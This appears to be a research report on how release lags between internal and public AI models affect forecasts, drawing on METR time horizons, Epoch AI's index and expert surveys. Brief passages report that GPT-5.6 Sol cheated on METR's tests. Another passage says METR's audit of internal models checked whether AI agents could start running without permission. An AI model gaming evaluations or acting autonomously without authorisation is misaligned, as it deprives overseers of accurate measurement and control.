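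Customers also did not receive all of Astra's abilities at once. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran that test without the product's safeguards. The version on general sale refuses to write even demonstration attacks, though OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for defenders over the following weeks. As with Fable 5, the release date therefore does not mark when customers gained access to the model's hacking skills.

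Five days after the launch, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. It had used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full timetable:

- The company had been training the model since 28 August.
- On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the famous Millennium Prize problems, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones.
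- The agents reached the Navier–Stokes result on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once.
- Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into Lean and checking it.
- OpenAI published on 8 September, while training continued.

Even these dates leave the start uncertain. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted a large, paused training run on 28 August. The matching dates suggest that this run produced the Navier–Stokes model. If so, some of the model's training came before the pause. OpenAI also moved the agents to a further-trained version partway through the work, so there is no single date on which the model was finished.

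Astra reached customers fairly quickly, but by then OpenAI was already training a much better model. Forecasters tend to treat the release lag for each model and the gap between the best internal and best public models as one quantity. The lag can be short even when the gap is large, especially if successive models differ a lot.

OpenAI kept using the internal model, giving it roughly 4,000 problems, and on 6 October published 722 manuscripts from it, grouped into 372 families of related results. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the model producing proofs "behind closed doors" in the month before publication. ETV Bharat reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so running costs alone probably don't explain why the model stayed internal. An internal version of Claude produced the proof of the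 Riemann hypothesis in November, so unreleased models at two companies were doing major mathematical research that autumn.

OpenAI did not release all of the output. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before it was published. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model, but it is unclear from the name alone whether this model produced the proofs.

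### The value of inside information

Shlegeris estimates that a job at a leading AI company, with access to private information that outsiders lack, would be as useful to him as knowing today everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now.

He reached it by considering what employees know about safety work, model capabilities and technical methods, and then making an overall judgment. The company staff he informally asked had a similar median view, but he says he would like someone to do a proper survey.

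The figure measures how useful information is to someone trying to make AI go well, not the lag before release. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable information concerns how companies train models to behave and prevent misuse, with capabilities second. He doubts that employees now learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders do, and he recalls that ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it.

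He talks to company researchers all the time and hears rumours, so a reader who relies on press releases would need to see further into the future than he would to learn the same things. He guesses that the job he imagines, an ordinary technical one, would close more than half of the gap in knowledge between him and the chief executive. The whole gap is larger than 2.5 months.

Outsiders learned about Mythos Preview well before they could use a model like it. The March leak came about a month after internal use began. The model's test results were available in April, but no comparable model was public until June.

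### METR's look inside four companies

Outsiders would not have to guess if an independent organization regularly tested internal models. METR tried this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also shared private information about the models' abilities, their own use of AI and the pace of progress.

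METR designed its assessment to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission, but it is also well suited to measuring release lags because it covers whatever models a company has on a given date, released or not. With two or more such assessments, a forecaster could see how good the internal models were and then look up when public models reached the same level.

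Anthropic's staff used an early Mythos Preview for the last three weeks of the testing window. By the time METR published in May, Anthropic had closed part of the gap between staff and outsiders by releasing its own evaluations and giving partners access, but ordinary customers still could not use the model. METR's public figures give an idea of the gap's size. At 80% reliability, the early Mythos Preview had a time horizon about twice the longest recorded for any other model.

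The arrangement had weaknesses as a source of data on lags. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and the companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so its report gives little indication of which had the largest hidden lead. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

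### What AI 2027 assumed

Hidden progress is central to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the years to 2027, published in April 2025. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, develops a model called Agent-1 internally and uses it to speed up its own research. In the scenario, the other companies are three to nine months behind.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, and it put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A lead over rivals is different from a release lag, but the two are connected, because if the nearest rival is two months behind, a company that withholds a model for seven months gives that rival five months to sell an equally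 good one.

A reader raised the release lag in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post. The reader had taken the scenario to mean that a company would keep Agent-1 to itself for at least four months and make great progress in private, but consumers seemed to be getting the best coding agents after about one month. One of the scenario's authors agreed and said that leaving the lag out of the grading was an oversight.

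The one-month figure is weak evidence, because the reader inferred it from release dates. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 two months and twelve days after Opus 4.5, and the reader guessed that the newer model did not yet exist internally when the older one came out. The reader also questioned whether any company was "in the lead", since each was ahead in different areas. If so, the lag should also differ from one ability to another.

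The grades covered only 2025. Twelve days after the post appeared, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, a model the company never released to the public. This does not make the scenario's prediction for 2025 correct, but it shows how quickly a lag estimated from one year's releases can go out of date.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The argument for a shorter lag is that competition pushes laboratories to release models sooner. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because it was far ahead, and that it probably could not do so now. The release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 fits this account. OpenAI was under pressure from Google, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red". Executives told Fortune (2025) that a few business customers, including Notion and Shopify, had been testing the model for several weeks. OpenAI had therefore finished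 the model before the code red, and competition can only have affected how soon it went on sale.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in 2026 suggests that developers may hold back models with dangerous skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 out of general caution about what a text generator might do. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Given such a specific reason, forecasters can expect similar treatment for the next model that makes a leap in hacking.

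Governments can also lengthen the lag or reverse a release. The US export controls that cut off access to Mythos also led Anthropic to withdraw the widely available Fable, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. A question about whether the public "can use" a model on a certain date may therefore have a different answer from one about whether the company has released it.

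Safety checks before internal use can also distort the measured lag. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for a day before wide internal use, and OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. If such a check grew from a day to a month and nothing else changed, customers would wait about a month longer. A lag counted from first internal use would stay the same, because the check delays both internal use and release.

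Automated research could widen the gap between internal and public models even if the delay before release stays the same. Suppose companies always release a model two months after it first works. If capability doubles every four months, the internal model is about 1.4 times as capable as the public one. If AI-driven research cuts the doubling time to one month, the internal model is four times as capable. Shlegeris adds that companies may increasingly sell finished applications, which earn more than access to the model and reveal less to outsiders about what it can do.

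Forecasters can reconcile the two views by estimating separate lags for different capabilities. For everyday skills such as office work, the recent cases suggest a lag of between a few weeks and four months. For hacking, forecasters should allow for a long restricted release and a real chance that the public never gets the full ability, even if a model is sold under the same name.

### Published results that nobody sells

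No company controls access to a method published in an open paper, so anyone with enough money and skill can build on it. How long the method takes to become a product depends on costs, reliability, regulation and demand. Engineers demonstrated driverless cars, for example, long before passengers could buy a ride in one.

A secret research result can become public through a paper instead of a product. Shlegeris notes that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are rules for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text, before Google DeepMind published them. No product launch date would have revealed that lag. A method can also reach customers before the result that made it famous. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad gold in July 2025, its researcher Jerry Tworek said the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train ChatGPT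 Agent, as The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent that month but kept the mathematical ability internal.

Researchers have systematically measured some related delays. GovAI tracks delays in releasing models in Europe, and found no publicly released model that arrived late in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks to compare models anyone can download with the best closed ones, and finds that the downloadable models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Both studies start from released models, so neither measures the time from paper to product.

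Properly measuring how long capabilities stay inside laboratories means starting from the papers. Suppose that four of ten published results become products, after 6, 8, 10 and 12 months, and the other six have led to nothing after two years. Someone who traces the four products back to their papers will report an average lag of nine months. Following all ten papers shows that two became products within nine months and four within two years, which is the record a forecaster needs when a new paper appears.

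## Extrapolating a trend when the newest models are unreleased

Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress usually fit a curve to models that outsiders have tested, so their data are weeks or months behind the laboratories' newest models. If the release lag is steady, they can correct for it with simple arithmetic. The correction is harder when the lag changes, when the data include an unreleased model, or when a benchmark has too few difficult tasks. METR's time horizon is the best-known such trend, and in 2026 an unreleased model reached the limit of what the metric could measure.

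### From task times to a trend line

For METR's original time horizon paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first timed human experts on two collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, because one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would distort an ordinary average.

The success curve that METR then fits to a model's results is logistic, meaning S-shaped, and has the form

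p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is shorter, at H divided by 4^(1/β). For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR's figures were at least 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. If the first figure is taken as exactly 16, β is about 0.85, and doubling the length of a task cuts the model's odds of success by a little under half.

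The last step is to plot each model's time horizon against its release date and fit an exponential, H = H₀ × 2^(d/D), where d is the number of days since the start and D is the doubling time. The fit uses only models that set a record when they came out. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either.

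METR's rule is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. Claude Opus 4.6 was listed 15 days after its release in February 2026, but GPT-5.2 took eight weeks. Other models are missing because METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a figure. Mythos Preview is listed even though only Anthropic's chosen partners could use it.

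### Which doubling time to use

In early 2026 METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which has 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The table gives the doubling times under both versions. Its last column applies the version 1.1 rates to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

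| Models in the fit | Original doubling time | Version 1.1 doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The choice of starting year changes the one-year forecast by a factor of almost five. The shortest window gave the best forecast for the next few months. It implied about 15 hours by early April 2026, and METR's figure for the early Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though this is a single, very uncertain data point.

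*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that the fast rate will probably not last beyond 2026 or 2027. Companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow very quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

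Changing the tasks also changed the slope. Under version 1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line since 2023 steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) kept the tasks the same and varied how human times were treated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the whole line moves up or down and its slope stays the same. The check could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope.

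A constant doubling time also need not mean constant progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat, so nobody can say that one model was a bigger leap than another.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among METR's 228 tasks, those that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as those that take half an hour, while above half an hour difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the easier range, so some of the growth since 2023 was probably easy to achieve.

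### How a release lag affects the trend

Suppose every model reaches the public L days after it first works in the laboratory. The best public model today then matches the best internal model of L days ago. If time horizons double every D days, today's best internal model has a time horizon 2^(L/D) times as long as the best public model's. For a lag of two and a half months, or 76 days, and a doubling time of 105 days, the factor is about 1.65. If the best public model had a time horizon of 10 hours, the best internal model would have one of about 16.5 hours.

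If public models trail internal ones by a constant L days, the two trends have the same slope, and a forecaster can estimate when a laboratory reaches a milestone internally by subtracting L from the date on the public trend. The same lag produces a larger capability gap when progress is faster. With a lag of 76 days, internal models are ahead by a factor of 1.3 if capability doubles every 196 days, and by a factor of 1.8 if it doubles every 89 days.

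Measurement delays widen the gap. On 2 September 2026, the newest entry on METR's list was still Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had begun using 190 days earlier. If time horizons doubled every 105 days, the best internal model's time horizon would by then have been about 3.5 times as long as Mythos Preview's.

A shrinking lag between laboratory results and releases makes the public trend steeper than the laboratories' own. If the lag falls from seven months to two over 24 months of releases, the public sees 29 months of laboratory progress in 24, and the public trend is 21% too steep. A true doubling time of 127 days would look like 105. Extrapolating the public trend for another two years would predict 124-fold growth, when the laboratories' own pace would give 54-fold. The prediction is too high because it assumes the lag will shrink by another five months, when only two months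 remain.

Changes in the lag between developing a model and releasing it can explain only a limited amount of apparent acceleration. To make progress look twice as fast for a year, the lag would have to fall by a whole year.

### The Mythos Preview jump

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, METR had not yet published a time horizon for it. One commentator estimated one from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems on which Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8%. The commentator used the timestamps of code changes to estimate how long the problems take people, assumed a logistic curve of the usual steepness, and calculated the 50% time horizon that would produce each score. The estimates were 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview.

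That is a 5.7-fold jump between announcements 61 days apart, from which another commentator calculated a doubling time of 24 days, compared with METR's recent figure of about four months. Someone pointed out in reply that the calculation paired the public release of Opus 4.6 with a preview of Mythos, and that Opus 4.6 had probably existed internally for some time before its release. The table shows how much the result depends on the dates and measurements. Calculations that use an internal date for Opus 4.6 assume it was one month before release.

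| Rise in 50% time horizon | Dates compared | Days | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 times, inferred from SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.6 release to Mythos Preview announcement | 61 | 24 days |
| 5.7 times | Internal Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview announcement | 91 | 36 days |
| 5.7 times | Internal use of Opus 4.6 to internal use of Mythos Preview | 49 | 20 days |
| 5.7 times | Opus 4.6 release to release of Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class | About 122 | 49 days |
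| 1.33 times, from METR's 12 and 16 hours | Opus 4.6 release to Mythos Preview announcement | 61 | 147 days |
| 4.6 times, using the top of METR's range for Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 release to Mythos Preview announcement | 61 | 28 days |

Better dates can make the jump from Opus to Mythos Preview look slower or faster. Moving only the Opus date back makes it look slower. But Mythos Preview was also used internally before its announcement, and comparing the two models by when internal use began makes the jump look faster. The measurement affects the result much more than the dates do. Using METR's central figures changes the doubling time from 24 days to 147.

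Those figures are very uncertain too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the early Mythos Preview, and says that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. It explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The two intervals overlap so much that the data fit both a doubling every few weeks and no progress at all.

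METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the early version. This figure is a better check on the commentator's method, because METR has plenty of tasks of about that length. The method had predicted 11 hours. Another participant in the discussion, who distrusted SWE-bench Verified and used a harder benchmark, had guessed between 2.5 and 4 hours. The April model was probably not enough of an improvement to bring the figure close to 11 hours.

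In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar point about the alarm that followed METR's result. He notes that a model can reach the limit of METR's tasks at a 50% success rate and still fall far short of it at 80% or 95%, and that the tasks cover only software. He also attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models. That distinction matters more for explaining the trend than for predicting what models and tools can do together.

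Switching to the 80% figure helps forecasters only briefly. From 3.1 hours, the 80% time horizon would reach 16 hours after about 2.4 doublings, which would take seven months at METR's fastest rate and ten at its rate since 2023. Building longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

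### Epoch AI's index

One way around a benchmark's ceiling is to combine many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model that does well on a hard benchmark gets a high score even if nobody has tested it on the easy ones. As models approach the maximum score on old benchmarks, Epoch AI can add harder ones without starting a new scale.

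Epoch AI's index uses 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and relies on developers' reported scores for the remaining 14, which are mostly older tests. If a model has several results on a benchmark, perhaps because it was tested at settings that allow different amounts of reasoning, the index uses the best. It also adjusts for lucky guesses and faulty questions, which made up 43% of the main tiers in the first version of FrontierMath.

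A model needs at least four benchmark scores to enter the index. This excludes systems known from a single announcement, such as the experimental models that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad. The index also depends partly on METR, because METR's time horizons are one of its 59 benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for acceleration: Epoch's own index, METR's 50% time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months, to test how useful each would have been to a forecaster at the time.

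Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best predictor of their scores was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

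Epoch AI dated models by their release, so a shrinking lag before release could have produced some of this acceleration, but not most of it. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, 19 months before the study. The lag would have had to fall by 19 months to double the apparent pace over that period on its own, and the longest documented lag for a major model is far shorter than that.

### Adding internal models to the chart

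Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, partly from internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. In April 2026 it used them to examine whether Mythos Preview was part of a faster trend. The estimated speed-up depended on which model marked the change. If the trend changed at Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it changed at Opus 4.6, progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3.

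Mythos Preview scored almost six points above the old trend, but Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, scored only about one point above it. Mythos Preview might therefore have been a one-time jump, perhaps because it was a bigger model, rather than the start of a faster trend.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic's pace, which included three internal models that were better than any public one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that one could still argue from the public models alone for a single step at Mythos and no other change, but that the internal models rule this out. With the internal models included, the estimated speed-up is about 1.9 times, almost exactly what the more cautious of Anthropic's two April estimates gave.

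The data on internal models do not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. On the two dates when the chart shows both an internal and a public model, the internal model is ahead by about 1.6 or 1.7 points, equivalent to three weeks of progress at the new rate.

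Adding internal models to the end of a public series can create a false acceleration. If the old points carry release dates and the new ones carry internal dates, the new points appear too early relative to the old ones by the lag between internal date and release. A three-week lag would make progress over one year on the chart look only about 6% too fast, but a four-month lag would make it look a third too fast. A forecaster who wants to mix the two kinds of model should first move the public ones back to their internal dates.

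### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, uses METR's public trend to estimate when the leading company will have an automated programmer internally. It extends the trend to the time horizon such a system would need, and lets the pace change as computing power grows and AI begins to speed up AI research.

If the doubling time D is constant, the wait to reach a target time horizon is D × log₂(target ÷ present time horizon), minus the release lag if the starting point is a public model. Suppose the target is a year of human work, or 2,000 hours, and the present time horizon is 16 hours. The target is then seven doublings away, which would take 1.7 years at METR's rate since 2024, 2.5 years at its rate since 2023 and 3.7 years at its rate since 2019. A target ten times as long adds another 3.3 doublings. A release lag of two or three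 months is small by comparison, so for such a distant milestone, forecasters should worry more about the doubling time and the target than about unreleased models.

The AI 2027 scenario of April 2025 treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. Isshiki (一色, 2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that the new model's central dates in December 2025 were May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay partly to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the model, put his own estimate at around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

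The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026, and by the middle of the year the group was also using evidence from inside laboratories. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed to be "happening in 2027 after all" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving the dates earlier but puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why people needed METR's study to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

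The forecasting model is very sensitive to recent data. After the Mythos announcement, one commentator entered a doubling time of one month and got a forecast of full automation of AI research in January 2027. Entering two months gave July 2027. Because the same Mythos result can imply a doubling time of either 24 or 147 days, a single preview model could move such a forecast by years.

### When extrapolation fails

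Extrapolation fails when a new method changes the trend, and outsiders see the change late because the method starts as research. OpenAI worked on o1 for at least ten months before releasing it. GPT-4o, released in May 2024 without o1's kind of reasoning, had a 50% time horizon of about five minutes. At the doubling time of 196 days, the best model 18 months later would have had a horizon of a little over half an hour, but Opus 4.5 had one of more than five hours.

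Measuring something closer to the research does not always improve a forecast. In late 2026 OpenAI published a chart of how well its models, including its next internal model, predict text after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A forecaster with private access to this measure alone would have predicted stagnation during the years when reasoning models advanced rapidly. The measure has since improved greatly, both from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and from GPT-6.2 to the internal model.

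Scores on a saturated benchmark flatten as they approach 100%, which looks like a slowdown, but converting them into time horizons can exaggerate progress. On SWE-bench Verified, the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% nearly quadruples the odds of success. At scores this high, small errors in the benchmark cause large errors in the forecast. If one problem in twenty is faulty and unsolvable, a score of 93.9% means that the model solved almost 99% of the others, which implies an even longer time horizon.

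METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the version 1.1 tasks as nearly saturated. In June, according to Metavert, METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests. On 20 November, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

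The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models do worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Even a correct extrapolation of a benchmark can overstate what a model does at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% time horizon inside OpenAI at no more than about three hours, whereas METR had measured at least 16 hours for a model announced six months earlier. Naam concludes in *The Most Important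 Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can do in practice, and finds that the gap at 80% success widened between June and October.

OpenAI's figures are less discouraging about the pace at 50%. In March its agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so by October they were doing better on tasks twice as long. That implies a doubling time of less than seven months on real work inside a laboratory, where no release lag needs correcting for.

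## Asking experts

Expert elicitation has had a disappointing record since 2022. Well-chosen panels have repeatedly forecast less AI progress than occurred, and several of the results that surprised them came from models that were not for sale at the time. In principle, experts should handle such results better than extrapolation does, because they can weigh rumours, hints from friends inside a company and announcements without a score, while a fitted curve includes only models that somebody has measured.

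### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveys people who publish at the leading machine learning conferences. In total, 2,778 researchers answered the 2023 edition, which Grace and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which reviewed the field in November 2025, cites no newer edition.

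Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch or writing a song that listeners could not distinguish from a new song by a popular musician. A task counted as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not the lab would choose to.

This definition is very generous to research results, because it counts internal models and even models that nobody has started to build. If a laboratory first performs a task on 1 June 2026, a team that had set out to do it in early June 2025 would have finished within a year, so the task was already feasible by then. The definition therefore puts every milestone at least a year before the first demonstration. But nobody can observe that date, and most conference authors don't work at the best resourced laboratories, so they can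 only guess what those laboratories could do if they tried.

Grace and colleagues also asked two groups of respondents different questions about complete automation. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the 2022 edition, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

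The order of these dates makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Slow adoption cannot explain the 69-year gap, because both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The respondents asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem more remote. If a change of wording can move the answer by decades, the survey cannot detect a release lag of a few months.

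The survey is also of little use for short-horizon forecasting. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event, and others gave their chances for fixed periods of at least ten years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so their 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 depends partly on the shape of those curves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* makes this criticism of earlier surveys in general, and adds that the method usually doesn't allow for sudden jumps. It also notes that AI Impacts paid people for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

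### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted forecasts that it could check. Between June and October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded accuracy and encouraged participants to argue with one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes.

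Four of the outcomes concerned what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
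| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but were still surprised by all of them. The outcomes all depend on the same advance in language models, so the experts' errors are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

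Some of the progress on MMLU that surprised forecasters had probably already happened inside a laboratory when they made their forecasts. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022, in the middle of the tournament, and reported a score of 86.4% on MMLU when it released the model the following March. The systems that won gold at the Olympiad, however, appeared almost three years after the tournament, so a participant with access to every laboratory in 2022 would not have found them.

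Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than simply predicting no change or extrapolating the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change prediction, but the median did not beat extrapolation.

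Predicting no change did well because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. It would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply. The result therefore doesn't show that a forecaster of AI should have predicted no change. It is a better argument for starting from a trend and asking anyone who departs from it to explain why.

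### How LEAP collects a forecast

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, LEAP, in June 2025. Each month the panellists answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning in writing. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions, so it can track whether the same people change their minds. The first three surveys collected forecasts from 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

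To choose the panel, the organisers listed people a government would be likely to consult, including highly cited researchers, people who wrote top-rated papers, economists who study technology, staff of policy institutes, and contributors to leading models. Unreleased results can enter the forecast if somebody on the panel knows about them. But employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people first invited and only 8% of those who answered. To correct for this, the organisers gave more weight to the laboratory staff who answered, which raised their share to 16%. If the employees who know most about an unreleased model are also the most likely to decline, giving their colleagues more weight will not supply the missing knowledge.

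Panellists then read a page of background for each question, usually with a baseline value. For FrontierMath, this value left out the higher score that OpenAI had announced for o3. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or roughly eight minutes a question, and most questions covered several dates. That is not long enough to research an unfamiliar benchmark, so the baseline probably influences this panel a great deal. The median superforecaster took 90 minutes.

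For a quantity such as a benchmark score, panellists give a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. For an event, they give a probability. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and adds prizes under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A panellist who has heard about an unreleased model can raise their forecasts without explaining why. It is unknown whether employees feel free to do even that.

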